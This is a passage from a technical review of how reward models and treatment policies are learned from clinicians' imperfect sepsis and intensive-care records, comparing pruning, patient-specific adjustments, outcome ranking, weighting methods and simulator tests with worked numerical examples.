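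### The smallest adjustment that makes the doctors right

To measure how much information must be missing if the doctors chose almost optimally, Benac and colleagues developed minimum-perturbation IRL, which has two phases.

The first phase is ordinary IRL, which gives one reward function shared by all patients. The analyst then freezes it. In the second phase, each patient gets a personal adjustment, z, which makes particular treatments more or less rewarding for that patient. The program looks for the smallest adjustments that make the recorded actions look optimal:

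minimise Σ ‖z‖ over all patients, subject to total mismatch ≤ ζ.

The mismatch measures how far the recorded actions are from the optimal policy, and ζ is the most mismatch the analyst will tolerate. In practice, the program minimises a weighted sum that includes the mismatch and the size of the adjustments. If every z is zero, the method reduces to ordinary IRL.

The program freezes the shared reward in the second phase so that the adjustments measure only what the recorded data leave unexplained. Because it still re-estimates the action values in that phase, a penalty keeps them close to their earlier estimates wherever z is zero.

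In the example, suppose the analyst wants the treatment each patient received to have a probability of 95%. At a temperature of 0.3, that treatment must be worth 0.88 more than the other. For a patient with low pressure, B starts 0.33 ahead, so the adjustment has to shift the comparison by 1.21. For everyone else, B is the right treatment and already leads by 0.33, so a shift of 0.55 is enough. The average shift across patients is 0.72. If the dataset had included blood pressure, the shared reward could have accounted for every choice, and no patient would have needed an adjustment.

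These sizes are meaningful only if the scale is fixed. If the program could also choose a multiplier for the adjustments, a z of 1.21 with a multiplier of 1 would have the same effect as a z of 0.00121 with a multiplier of 1,000. The program would then minimise z by choosing an enormous multiplier, and almost no information would seem to be missing.

Benac and colleagues prevent this with kernels, which are bumps of fixed height placed among the possible measurements. A patient's reward becomes

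r(x, a) = shared reward(x, a) + Σ κ(x, μ_k) z_{k,a}, with κ(x, μ_k) = exp(−‖x − μ_k‖²/2σ²).

Here x is the patient's current measurements, μ_k is the centre of kernel k, and z_{k,a} is the adjustment to treatment a near that centre. A kernel equals 1 at its centre, 0.61 at a distance of σ and about 0.01 at 3σ. Because its height is fixed at 1, one kernel can add 1.21 to a reward only if its z is at least 1.21. The size of a patient's adjustment is the sum of the absolute values of its z's.

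The kernels also keep adjustments local, so the model can represent a patient who needs unusual treatment at low blood pressure and ordinary treatment otherwise. Each adjustment covers the whole stay and counts once, however many decisions it affects. This suits a single missing fact, such as a drug allergy, that may influence treatment every day.

### Tests with hidden information

Benac and colleagues first tested the method on simulations in which they knew what information was missing. In the navigation tasks, a traveller crosses a square and turns left or right at the centre, depending on a hidden variable. The learning program receives only the traveller's position. Two further versions add a second turn, which depends either on the same hidden variable or on a separate one.

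The cancer simulator covers 30 monthly decisions about chemotherapy for a slow-growing brain tumour, with some measurements hidden from the program. Each simulation supplied 500 trajectories. The real data were 1,684 intensive care stays from MIMIC-IV in which patients had low blood pressure. They included 14 clinical measurements plus time, and the treatment options were no treatment, a vasopressor, fluids or both.

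The table shows how often each method matched the recorded actions. For navigation, it counts only the places where the traveller has to turn.

| Task | What the program sees | Ordinary IRL | With adjustments | Average size of z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, one turn | Position | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Navigation, two turns, one hidden variable | Position | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Navigation, two turns, two hidden variables | Position | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
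| Cancer | All but one measurement | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Cancer | Time and two measurements | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
| Cancer | Time | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care | All measurements | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care | Time and uninformative measurements | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care | Time | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

The navigation results are the best evidence that the adjustments grow with the amount of hidden information. Adding a second turn governed by the same hidden variable barely changed their size, while adding a second hidden variable more than doubled it. The adjustments also fell into two groups with one hidden variable and four with two, as expected. In the cancer simulator, the adjustments grew as the researchers hid more information. When the program's only input was the time, the adjustments were largest around months 3, 9 and 22, where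 ordinary IRL did worst.

In intensive care, adding uninformative measurements barely changed the size of the adjustment, while adding all the measurements cut it by more than half, as it should if it measures missing information. But the match of about 90% is weaker evidence than it looks. With 30 kernels and four treatments, the model has 120 adjustable numbers for each stay, and the data contain only about 59 decisions per stay. The penalty on size keeps most of those numbers small, but a model this flexible can still fit many decisions whatever caused them. The program also fits each patient's adjustment to the same decisions it then tries to match.

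Benac and colleagues note that the best earlier methods matched only 50–60% of actions on this task. Those methods had no patient-specific adjustments, so the results aren't directly comparable. The researchers also warn that kernels become hard to learn when there are many measurements.

### The same records under two explanations

Now suppose that B is better for all patients, and that the doctors who gave A were wrong. The records are the same as before, so the method finds the same adjustments of 1.21 and 0.55. Their size shows how much information must be missing if the doctors were right, but not whether the doctors were right. Benac and colleagues acknowledge that the choice between the explanations depends on whether one trusts the data collection or the doctors, and they choose to trust the doctors. They didn't add real mistakes in any of their experiments to see what the adjustments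 would look like.

In this example, the patients who got A have both the largest reward loss and the largest adjustment, so pruning deletes their stays, while adjustment keeps them and doesn't count the choice of A as a mistake. Two of the researchers, Leo Benac and Finale Doshi-Velez, worked on both methods.

The pattern of decisions within a stay offers a limited clue to whether a departure reflects missing information. A single adjustment easily accounts for a doctor who gives treatment A throughout, but not for one who switches between A and B while the readings stay the same. Erratic mistakes should therefore be harder to attribute to missing information. But a single adjustment accounts for a doctor's consistent bad habit as easily as for a patient's allergy, so the pattern can't distinguish between them.

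Theoretical results show that this ambiguity is general. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, proves that observational data alone cannot establish whether advisers use private information to direct help to the right students. Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, proves that every pattern of choices is consistent with perfect judgment if the decision-maker's preferences may depend on every recorded characteristic, or if the unobserved outcomes could have been anything. Doctors have been shown to make some systematic mistakes, so assuming they are near-optimal is as risky as assuming the majority is right.

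### Reasons that vital signs do not show

Some departures have reasons unrelated to a doctor's reading of the illness. General practices in Scotland could record an accepted reason for not meeting a quality standard with a particular patient. *Incentivised chronic disease management and the inverse equity hypothesis* reproduces the list of reasons, which includes terminal illness, extreme frailty, allergy, patient refusal and lack of a necessary service. *From exception to insight*, a study of appeals in a national quality programme, adds patients who arrive too late for treatment to work. Blood pressure and lactate reveal few of these reasons. Bovenzi and colleagues acknowledge that doctors' behaviour varies with patients' circumstances and available resources, but their model includes no information about resources or patients' wishes.

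In the sepsis model, a doctor who respects a patient's wish not to be ventilated may lose reward at every reading. Similarly, when two patients need the last free ventilator, a model that considers each patient separately may count the doctor's choice as a mistake whichever patient gets it.

Leaving such stays out may still be right. A patient's refusal is not evidence of how well ventilation works, so removing the stay could improve a reward meant for patients who would accept ventilation. But in the example of treatments A and B, the deleted stays were the only evidence on how to treat low blood pressure. Whether to delete a stay therefore depends on why the doctor departed from the usual choice, and deleting it shouldn't be taken to mean that the doctor chose badly.

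Data processing can also create departures by putting patients who need different treatments in the same state. In another of their studies, Benac and colleagues sort mean blood pressure into two categories, below and above 70 mmHg, so patients with pressures of 45 and 68 can end up in the same state.

Carrying old readings forward causes a different problem. Suppose a nurse records a blood pressure of 75 at eight o'clock. At 8:40 the monitor shows 50 and the doctor starts a vasopressor, but the next entry isn't until nine. The record then shows a vasopressor given at a pressure of 75. This mismatch is more likely when the doctor reacts quickly. Analysts can check for such artefacts by using finer states and leaving out decisions that follow an old reading. If a stay's score recovers after these changes, the doctor probably did nothing unusual.

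### Learning how patients respond from what doctors choose

When the analyst has misjudged what a treatment does, *Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning*, the study with the two pressure categories, corrects the estimate by treating the doctors as near-optimal and the reward as known. Treatments the doctors use must then be close in value, and treatments they avoid must be clearly worse. If Q is the action value and ε a margin that the analyst sets, the estimated transition probabilities have to satisfy

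Q(s, used) − Q(s, avoided) ≥ ε and |Q(s, used) − Q(s, also used)| ≤ ε.

For the intensive care data, a treatment counts as used if doctors gave it in at least 5% of the recorded visits to a state. The method then picks, from the transition probabilities that obey these rules, the ones closest to the observed frequencies. A Bayesian version produces a range of acceptable estimates, which shows how uncertain they are.

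Suppose that 98 of 100 similar patients got the usual drug and 60% of them recovered, while the other two got a rare drug and both recovered. A program that relied on these raw recovery rates would switch everyone to the rare drug. If recovery is worth 1 and ε is 0.1, the usual drug's estimated recovery rate must be at least 10 percentage points higher than the rare drug's. The estimates closest to the data are then about 61% for the usual drug and 51% for the rare one, so the program would no longer switch everyone because of two lucky recoveries.

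The same rules can hide much of a real benefit. On the ward where doctors customarily wait, leaving 70% of patients untreated, 80% of treated patients recover and 40% of untreated ones do. Doctors use both options often, so the rules force the two estimated values to within 0.1 of each other. The estimates become 59% and 49%, which shrinks the benefit from 40 points to 10. More records wouldn't help, because the rules override the data. A larger ε would allow the full difference, but Benac and colleagues choose ε by how well the resulting policy matches doctors' actions in held-out records, which again assumes that the doctors are right.

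In simulated worlds with near-optimal experts, the method chose a near-optimal action in 76% of states, compared with 43% for raw frequencies. On data from 1,684 intensive care stays, it recommended a treatment that doctors commonly used in 100% of states, compared with 52% for raw frequencies. The rules guarantee the 100%, so it isn't evidence of better medicine. The method also requires a fully observed state. If blood pressure were missing, it would rate A and B almost equally, although each is much better for a different group of patients.

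### Outcomes, notes and the luck of the rota

Outcomes can sometimes show that doctors have useful information that is missing from the record. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) studied 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the gut, whom doctors either admitted to hospital or sent home. The researchers paired patients who were identical on all nine characteristics used in a standard risk score. If doctors had no further useful information, swapping the two decisions within a pair would be as likely to improve them as to make them worse.

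Among 1,000 identical pairs, there were 44 in which both the decisions and the outcomes differed. In 42 of those, the doctors had admitted the patient who turned out to need admission, compared with about 22 expected by chance. The doctors evidently knew something that was not in the score, perhaps that a patient was taking blood thinners.

Yet the clinicians were less accurate overall than the score. They admitted 86% of patients and were right 55% of the time, while admitting everyone who scored above 1 would have been right 60% of the time and missed hardly any more patients in need. So the same decisions can reflect both hidden information and poor judgment. Alur and colleagues caution that their test does not account for decisions that change the outcome. This is a serious obstacle to using it in intensive care, where treatment is meant to change the outcome.

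Reading the full chart can recover some of what the data fields omit. Rhee, Train and colleagues (2025) had clinicians review the charts of 590 sepsis patients at four US teaching hospitals (*Complex Sepsis Presentations, SEP-1 Compliance, and Outcomes*). In 43% of cases, care had departed from the government's sepsis measure, which specifies tests, antibiotics and fluids. Compared with patients whose care met the measure, these patients more often were confused or otherwise mentally impaired (36% versus 28%), needed a bedside procedure (22% versus 12%), and had a main problem other than a bacterial infection (33% versus 21%).

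At first, compliance appeared to save lives, with an odds ratio for death of 0.60. The ratio rose to 0.86 after adjusting for age, other diseases, source of infection and severity. It rose to 1.08, which means no apparent benefit, after also adjusting for the complications that reviewers had found. The margin of error on the final figure is wide (0.61 to 1.91), so a real benefit remains possible. Two obvious explanations for departing from the measure, limits on care and difficulty placing a drip, were not significantly more common where care had departed from it. Complications can make a delay understandable without showing that it was right.

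For pruning, reviewers could read a mix of low-scoring and high-scoring stays without knowing which is which. Otherwise they may find a plausible excuse in every low-scoring chart because they are looking for one. Notes written at the time are also useful, and *Discretion in the Loop* uses advisers' logs of their meetings with students in this way. But a doctor may leave the real reason out of the notes or add a justification afterwards.

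When chance determines which doctor a patient sees, comparing the doctors' results provides evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's account of the decisions. Suppose two emergency doctors each see 100 comparable patients. The first sends 90 home, and 9 of them become seriously ill. At most 19 of the 100 were therefore at risk, counting all 10 admitted patients. The second doctor sends 50 home, and 15 of them become seriously ill. Since the two groups are comparable, at most 4 of the 50 patients the second doctor admitted were at risk. This doctor admitted a group with a risk of at most 8% and sent home a group with a risk of 30%, which no hidden information can justify if the aim was to admit patients at risk.

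Rambachan applies this kind of reasoning to New York judges, who decide which defendants to release before trial. The test assumes that some recorded characteristics affect a judge's predictions but not the judge's preferences. At least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes that no private information could explain.

Emergency departments offer similar conditions. *Variation in Physician Practice Styles within and across Emergency Departments* reports that, at a given hospital and time, patients are assigned to doctors almost at random. Assignment is less clearly random in intensive care, but rotas may help. *Intensivists' base specialty of training is associated with variations in mortality* describes three Calgary units where senior doctors worked one-week shifts with full responsibility for each patient's daily plan. Under such a rota, a patient who arrives on Sunday may get a different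 doctor from one who arrives on Monday, for reasons unrelated to their illness.

*Instrumental variable approaches for estimating time-varying treatment effects in comparative effectiveness research* estimates the effects of treatments that change over time by using shifts in doctors' preferences for one drug, which don't depend on the individual patient. Applied to vasopressors, this method could show whether patients do better under doctors who give them more readily. It would work only if those doctors didn't differ in other ways that affect survival. It would also measure the effect of a habit across many patients, so it couldn't show whether any single departure was a mistake.

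## Weighting and ranking imperfect decisions instead of deleting them

Pruning gives each stay a weight of one or zero, so a stay just below the cutoff is discarded even if most of the care was good. Several research groups have tried to keep imperfect records and give the poor parts less influence. Most of them also judge quality by something other than doctors' consensus, usually the patient's outcome. This can correct bad habits that a whole ward shares, but it can also make good care of very sick patients look bad.

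### What deletion throws away

In the earlier example of a hospital with 200 careless stays, each stay had 20 decisions and doctors got 15% of them wrong. Deleting all 200 stays would remove 600 errors along with 3,400 good decisions.

Pruning harms estimates for rare patient states the most. If 20 readings belong to one rare state, and 14 of them come from stays that score badly because the patients were hard to treat, pruning leaves only six. The 95% margin of error for a recovery rate in that state then grows from about 22 percentage points to about 40. Analysts can avoid part of this loss by estimating transition probabilities from all the stays and using the pruned set only for the reward, because even a bad decision shows how patients respond to it.

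In robotics, Hejna and colleagues found that filtering out poor demonstrations usually helped, but on the harder of two tasks with a real robot arm, putting a pen in a cup, training on all the demonstrations worked slightly better. They suspect that a harder task needs more data, even if some of it is poor.

One remedy is to delete smaller pieces. *SCIZOR* (2025) criticises existing robotics methods for discarding whole trajectories, and instead filters individual state-action pairs. But robot recordings, like hospital records, rarely include a reward for each step, so it is hard to tell which steps were poor.

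Another remedy is to replace the cutoff with a gradual weight, but that doesn't help if the weight still comes from consensus. On the ward where doctors wrongly leave 70% of patients untreated, each correct treatment has a deviation score of exp(−0.26) = 0.77. Using these scores as weights lowers the treated share from 30% to 25% and the inferred value of normal pressure from −0.64 to −0.83. Deleting 20 stays lowered that value to −1.46, so weighting shifts it less, but in the same wrong direction. Correcting the error requires outside information, such as a known bound on each doctor's mistakes or a separate judgement of which stays went well.

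### Ranking whole stays

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) introduced T-REX, a method that learns from a ranking of demonstrations. The analyst needs to know only which of two trajectories was better, and neither has to be good. If R₁ and R₂ are the total learned rewards of two trajectories, the probability that the second ranks higher is

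exp(R₂)/(exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

This is the soft policy's formula applied to whole trajectories, with a temperature of 1. If two trajectories have total rewards of 1 and 2, the second ranks higher with probability 73%. The program adjusts the reward to make the given ranking as probable as possible.

A ranking shows the direction of improvement, so the learned reward can lead to better behaviour than any of the demonstrations. T-REX did much better than its demonstrators on Atari video games, even with modest errors in the ranking. Extrapolating beyond the demonstrations is riskier with patients. If stays with blood pressures of 55, 60 and 65 mmHg are ranked from worst to best, the learned reward may keep rising at pressures high enough to harm the patient.

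The ward where doctors customarily wait shows why it helps to keep the patients who didn't recover. Of 100 patients, doctors treat 30, of whom 24 recover, and leave 70 untreated, of whom 28 recover. If the analyst deletes everyone who didn't recover, 24 treated and 28 untreated patients remain, so waiting still looks like the usual choice. If the analyst instead ranks every patient who recovered above every patient who didn't, and lets the reward depend on the treatment, the result changes. There are 1,176 pairs of a treated and an untreated patient in which only one recovered. The treated patient recovered in 1,008 of them and the untreated patient in 168. The learned reward for treating is log(1,008/168) = 1.79, so the program treats everyone, although doctors left most patients untreated.

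That works because the patients were equally ill. On the earlier ward with 100 mild and 100 severe cases, doctors gave a helpful drug mostly to the severe ones, and 63 of the 120 treated patients recovered, compared with 58 of the 80 untreated. Among pairs in which only one patient recovered, the same calculation gives 1,386 where that patient was treated and 3,306 where that patient was untreated. The learned reward for treating is −0.87, so the program withholds a drug that helps everybody. If the analyst compares only patients of the same severity, the one who recovered was treated in 71% of pairs, and the reward for treating becomes positive.

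*Resolving Prognostic Heterogeneity Among Patients with Identical Illness Severity Scores in Sepsis* (2026) shows that outcome rankings tend to measure how ill patients are. This three-site pilot study ranked periods of sepsis treatment by outcome and applied T-REX. The learned score separated survivors from non-survivors even among patients who had looked equally ill on arrival. The paper presents the score as an index of severity and also suggests using it to train programs that recommend doses. That is reasonable for a reward that depends on the patient's state, since doctors want their patients to be less ill. But a stay may have a low total because the patient was very sick, even if the doctors did everything right.

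The ranking doesn't have to come from outcomes. *TROFI* (2025) adapts T-REX to fixed datasets by learning a reward from a ranked subset of the trajectories and using it to label the rest. A hospital could ask clinicians to compare a few hundred pairs of charts, although those clinicians might share the ward's habits. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) produces a ranking without human judgement by adding noise to the demonstrated behaviour and assuming that noisier behaviour is worse. That assumption is false on the ward with the waiting custom, where choosing at random would do better than the doctors.

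### Soft weights for whole stays

Islam (2026), in *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, a doctoral dissertation, presents a method called HALIDE that gives better trajectories more influence. It builds on an earlier method, THEMES, which divides each trajectory into phases and learns a policy for each kind of phase, because a doctor's aims change as a patient improves or gets worse. HALIDE adds a weight:

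w = 1/(1 + exp(−αz)),

where z is the trajectory's quality, in standard deviations above or below the average, and α sets how sharply the weight responds to it. With α at 1, a stay one standard deviation above average has a weight of 0.73, and a stay one below has a weight of 0.27. No stay has a weight of zero. The program multiplies the log-probability of each recorded action by the weight of its stay. If the better stays all chose treatment and an equal number of worse stays all chose to wait, the learned policy would treat 73% of the time.

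Islam first tested HALIDE on 244 students who chose how to work through probability problems in a computer tutor. The quality measure was how much their test scores improved. F1 measures agreement with recorded choices on a scale from 0 to 1. Training on the 94 most successful students gave an F1 of 0.742. Adding the other students with equal weights lowered it to 0.716, and adding them with quality weights raised it to 0.782.

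The students took a test before they started, so the measure accounts for what they already knew. Hospitals have no equally good baseline. Islam's next method estimates the quality of hospital stays using a model that predicts septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure during sepsis. HALIDE's hospital weights presumably come from a similar model. Islam warns that such rankings can reflect differences in case mix and in clinicians' experience.

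The hospital tests used 8,188 stays from MIMIC-III, 5,110 from the Mayo Clinic and 3,726 from Christiana Care, a health system in Delaware. Half of the patients in each dataset had septic shock. The table gives F1 scores.

| Training data | MIMIC-III | Mayo Clinic | Christiana Care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert stays, equal weights | 0.848 | 0.643 | 0.696 |
| Expert stays, quality weights | 0.846 | 0.679 | 0.722 |
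| All stays, equal weights | 0.852 | 0.660 | 0.654 |
| All stays, quality weights (HALIDE) | 0.869 | 0.678 | 0.627 |

HALIDE scored highest on MIMIC-III, but it beat equal weights by only 0.017, and the standard deviation between test runs was 0.13. At the Mayo Clinic, it tied with weighted expert stays. On the smallest dataset, Christiana Care, it scored lowest of the four, and weighted expert stays scored highest. Islam suggests that extra data of mixed quality adds less when there are already enough expert stays. These results therefore support weighting expert stays somewhat more than they support adding the poor stays back.

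F1 is also a limited measure of success here because it measures agreement with what doctors did, so correcting a common mistake would lower a policy's score.

### Separate weights for single decisions

A single weight for a stay gives its best and worst decisions the same influence. Islam addresses this with a second method, CCHAL, which gives each decision its own weight:

weight = credit × criticality.

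Credit is an estimate of how much a decision contributed to the quality of its stay. The program computes a value for each decision so that the average over each stay is close to that stay's quality, and similar treatments of similar patients get similar values. Suppose one stay has a quality of 0.9 and contains decisions A and B, while another has a quality of 0.3 and contains A and C. If the three decisions are otherwise unrelated, the smallest values that fit are 0.8 for A, 1.0 for B and −0.2 for C. The program standardises these values and converts them to numbers between 0 and 1, giving credits of 0.61, 0.70 and 0.15.

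C gets little credit because it occurred only in the bad stay. It may have been a mistake, or something doctors do for patients who are already dying.

Criticality measures how differently doctors treated patients in a similar condition in successful and failed cases. The program finds the 15 most similar readings from patients who avoided shock and the 15 most similar from patients who didn't, then compares how often doctors chose each treatment in the two groups. If they treated 12 of the 15 in the successful group and 3 of the 15 in the failed group, the criticality is 0.21 before rescaling, and Decision B would have a weight of 0.70 × 0.21 = 0.15. If they treated 12 of the 15 in both groups, the criticality and the weight would both be zero.

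Criticality depends on the patient's condition, not on the treatment chosen. The three successful patients doctors didn't treat get the same criticality as the 12 they treated, so only credit can distinguish the two choices.

CCHAL uses these weights to learn a policy from the successful stays. It then learns a reward that should be higher for successful stays than for failed ones, using the same kind of paired comparison as T-REX. To limit confounding by severity, CCHAL measures criticality by comparing only patients who had the same level of risk before treatment. But when it learns the reward, it pairs every success with every failure, whatever their starting risk.

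A further problem is that the definition of failure includes a treatment. In these datasets, a patient with a diagnosis code for septic shock counts as a case if their blood pressure stayed low or if they received any vasopressor. If the program can choose vasopressors, or treatments that tend to be given with them, it may learn to avoid those actions because giving a vasopressor can cause a stay to be labeled a failure.

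Islam compared CCHAL with THEMES and with versions of CCHAL that each lacked one part. The table again shows F1 scores.

| Method | MIMIC-III | Mayo Clinic | Christiana Care |
|---|---|---|---|
| THEMES | 0.936 | 0.838 | 0.668 |
| CCHAL | 0.935 | 0.861 | 0.675 |
| CCHAL without credit for single decisions | 0.867 | 0.702 | 0.629 |
| CCHAL without criticality | 0.869 | 0.691 | 0.629 |
| CCHAL without failed stays in the reward step | 0.873 | 0.686 | 0.630 |

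The full CCHAL method scores slightly higher than THEMES on two datasets and ties on the third. Islam concludes from the reduced versions of CCHAL that all three parts contribute independently. But THEMES has none of these parts, and it beats every version of CCHAL that has two of them, by about 0.14 on the Mayo Clinic data. For the parts to be useful, any two would have to lower the score, and adding the third would have to more than reverse the loss. That is possible, but a simpler explanation would be that the full and reduced versions also differed in some other setting.

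The dissertation's claim that CCHAL outperforms HALIDE is also hard to check, because the comparison has no HALIDE row. We can't combine the two tables either, because THEMES scores 0.838 at the Mayo Clinic in one and at most 0.679 in the other, even with weights. The procedure may also inflate CCHAL's results, because it calculates credit once for the whole dataset, before setting aside test patients, and the printed algorithm picks the policy that does best on the test data.

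For one patient from Christiana Care, CCHAL recommended a first treatment 65 minutes after arrival, while the doctors waited 486 minutes. Islam presents this as a prompt response to abnormal vital signs. The recommendation could equally have been premature, and a single record isn't enough to tell which.

### Rules written with clinicians

In *Smart Imitator*, Perera, Liu and colleagues (2025) wrote rules with clinicians to identify harmful steps, to avoid assuming that every decision in a survivor's stay was good and every decision before a death was bad. Their data covered 12,305 sepsis patients from MIMIC-IV, divided into four-hour steps.

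The basic rule flags a step if three things are true at the next reading:

- the patient's SOFA score, which measures organ failure, has risen
- lactate has risen and is at least 4
- mean blood pressure is below 70 or above 80 mmHg

Perera and colleagues recognised that a patient can get worse despite the best available treatment, so they added a comparative rule. A step gets one point if the SOFA score rises, one if lactate rises and is above 2, and one if blood pressure falls and is below 65. The rule flags the step if it has more points than the average for patients in a similar condition. If that average is 1.2, the rule flags steps with two or three points.

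They describe this rule as penalising a treatment only when a better one existed, but the formula doesn't include the treatment. If two patients in similar condition get the same drug, the rule can flag only the one who deteriorates. Suppose a rule flags every patient whose pressure stays low in the original blood-pressure example, where doctors treat 79% of patients. Doctors rightly treated 56% of the flagged patients, so most of the flags are wrong. But doctors treated 88% of the unflagged patients, so a program that compares the two groups would still learn that treatment is better. Differences in severity within a group of similar patients could still mislead the program.

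Smart Imitator then builds three policies. One imitates the flagged steps, another learns to resemble the unflagged steps and avoid the flagged ones, and a third mixes the two equally. The program applies all three to the recorded conditions of other patients and ranks the results by assuming that the policy based on unflagged steps is best, the mixture second and the imitation of flagged steps worst. It learns a reward from this ranking, again by paired comparison, and then a treatment policy. The recorded conditions don't change with the treatment a policy picks, so the ranking adds no evidence about what the alternative treatments would have done.

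With the comparative rule, the estimated mortality was 11.9%, compared with 14.8% for the best competing program and 21.4% for the doctors. Nobody treated patients with the new policy. Perera and colleagues grouped recorded stays by expected reward and calculated the mortality in each group, so the estimate assumes that a higher expected reward would bring lower mortality. Patients who are less ill to begin with probably have higher expected rewards and die less often, whatever the treatment. The effective sample size, a measure of how much of the test data is informative about a policy, was 860 for the new policy and 37,915 for the doctors' own. The new policy's figure is only about 2% of the doctors', which makes the estimate weak evidence for a three-percentage-point improvement over the best competing program.

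### Scores from discharge summaries

Doctors also write down how a stay went. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, published in April 2026, uses a language model to turn discharge summaries into a ranking. The model reads each summary and gives the stay a score:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Sudden or early death that treatment might have prevented |
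| 2 | Death after a long or largely irreversible decline |
| 3 | Survival with severe lasting damage or little time left |
| 4 | Partial recovery |
| 5 | Good recovery |

The model also rates how informative the summary is about sepsis treatment, from 0 to 1. A second program then learns a reward from pairs of stays. Each pair's weight is the difference in scores multiplied by both ratings, so pairs with clearly different scores and informative summaries count most. For example, a pair with scores of 5 and 3 and ratings of 0.9 and 0.8 has a weight of 2 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.44, while a pair with scores of 4 and 3 and both ratings of 0.5 has a weight of 0.25.

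Three clinicians scored 150 of the summaries. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the language model's agreement with them was 0.910, and their agreement with each other was 0.917. The model evidently scores summaries much as clinicians do. But the summaries may not be a good guide to the quality of treatment. Their writers know how the stay ended, and they may describe the ward's usual practice as timely and appropriate simply because it is usual.

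The learned reward reflects more than survival. Across 25,370 intensive care stays from MIMIC-IV, its correlation with days free of organ support was 0.48, compared with 0.38 for a reward based only on death. For the patient's condition at discharge, the correlations were 0.59 and 0.41. When the researchers shuffled the scores among patients and relearned the reward, the correlations nearly vanished, so the learning procedure doesn't produce them by itself.

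The scale is meant to account for severity by separating preventable deaths from inevitable ones, but every death still ranks below every survival. A patient with advanced cancer who dies despite excellent care gets a 2, while one who survives poor care gets at least a 3.

Severity of illness may also affect the test of the final policy. The study found that patients did better when their doctors' treatment was closer to what the policy recommends, even after adjusting for age, organ failure and other measures of illness. The policy differed most from other policies in how much fluid and vasopressor patients received. A policy that recommends modest doses will differ most from the choices of doctors who gave large ones, and those doctors were often treating the sickest patients. The paper describes its results as associations, not effects of the policy.

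### Consensus and outcomes fail on different wards

Two wards allow a direct comparison with pruning: the one with the waiting custom and the one whose mild and severe patients share one state. Treating everyone would produce the most recoveries on both. The table shows how often the learned policy treats patients when quality is measured only by whether the patient recovered.

| What the analyst does | Waiting custom | Mixed severity |
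|---|---|---|
| Copies the records | 30% | 60% |
| Prunes the 20% of stays that depart from the usual choice | 12.5% | 75% |
| Deletes patients who did not recover | 46% | 52% |
| Gives recovered patients a weight of 0.73 and others 0.27, as HALIDE might | 38% | 56% |
| Keeps recovered patients and weights their treatments by credit, as in CCHAL | 67% | 30% |

Pruning by consensus makes the policy worse on the first ward and better on the second, while weighting by credit does the opposite. HALIDE's soft weights change both policies only a little, so they can neither reverse a bad habit nor do much harm. Ranking by T-REX's formula changes the policies most, since a program that maximises the learned reward treats everyone on the first ward and nobody on the second. An analyst who suspects a shared bad habit therefore has good reason to use outcomes, but only if severity is recorded in enough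 detail to compare similarly ill patients.

The methods also differ in how much data they use. HALIDE keeps every stay, while CCHAL excludes failed stays from policy learning and uses them only for comparison. The method based on discharge summaries needs a matching summary for each stay, which favours patients with thorough records. Keeping more data helps most with rare conditions, but for those conditions a few unlucky outcomes can also distort a weight.

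Pruning is easier to inspect because it produces a list of deleted stays, and a clinician can open each chart and see which decisions lost the most reward. Smart Imitator's flags are just as easy to read, and a clinician could dispute the lactate threshold, but neural networks perform every later step. The language model writes a short reason for each score, which a reviewer can check against the summary. CCHAL is the hardest to follow because the credit for one decision depends on similar decisions throughout the dataset.

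An analyst can judge a decision by both consensus and outcomes. If it departs from consensus and similar patients treated that way did worse than others of the same severity, the analyst has two fairly separate reasons to give it less weight. If the two measures disagree, clinicians may share a bad habit or the records may be missing something about the patients, so those charts are the most useful for a clinician to review.

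## How a pruned reward model can be tested

Researchers often judge a learned treatment policy by how closely it matches doctors' decisions. By that measure, a pruned model can score better while becoming more dangerous. On the ward where doctors wrongly leave 70% of patients untreated, a policy of treating nobody matches 70% of their decisions, while treating everyone matches only 30%. If the analyst deletes the 20 worst-scoring stays, in all of which the patient was correctly treated, the policy of treating nobody matches 87.5% of the decisions in the remaining 80.

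A useful test must be able to show that the doctors' choices were wrong, so it needs evidence other than their usual choices. This could come from a simulator, patients' outcomes, an outside clinician's reading of the charts, or a new experiment.

### Planting errors in a simulator

A tester who sets the reward in a simulator knows how good every treatment is. The tester generates stays from a good policy, corrupts some of them, and runs the whole pruning procedure without using the reward. The tester then checks how many of the corrupted stays the procedure deletes. If 20% of stays are corrupted and the procedure deletes 20% of all stays, random deletion would remove a fifth of the corrupted ones, so pruning with a useful score must delete many more. The tester also checks how simulated patients fare under the policy learned from the remaining stays.

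Random and systematic errors need separate tests. For random errors, the simulated doctors make some of their decisions at random. For systematic errors, they all make the same wrong choice for one kind of patient, and the tester raises the share of such decisions until pruning starts to remove good decisions. In the blood-pressure example, this happens when doctors follow the waiting custom in 37% of decisions. Nobody knows the figure for a model with 200 states, and Bovenzi and colleagues tested their method only on real records.

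*ICU-Sepsis* (Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas, 2024) presents a simulator that could be used to test a pruned reward model. The simulator is built from the records of about 17,000 sepsis patients in MIMIC-III. It has 716 states, 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor dose, and a reward of 1 for survival. Its transition table is public, so a tester can calculate exactly what share of simulated patients would survive under any policy. The share is 78% under the policy estimated from doctors' treatment choices and 88% under the best possible policy.

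Choosing treatments at random also gives 78%, so simulated doctors who err at random may do no measurable harm. This is partly because the simulator models a treatment in a given state only if doctors gave it there more than 20 times. Any other treatment gets the average effect of those that meet this threshold. If a tester planted a reckless overdose that real doctors never give, it would work about as well as ordinary care. The planted errors should therefore be the worst of the treatments that doctors commonly use in each state.

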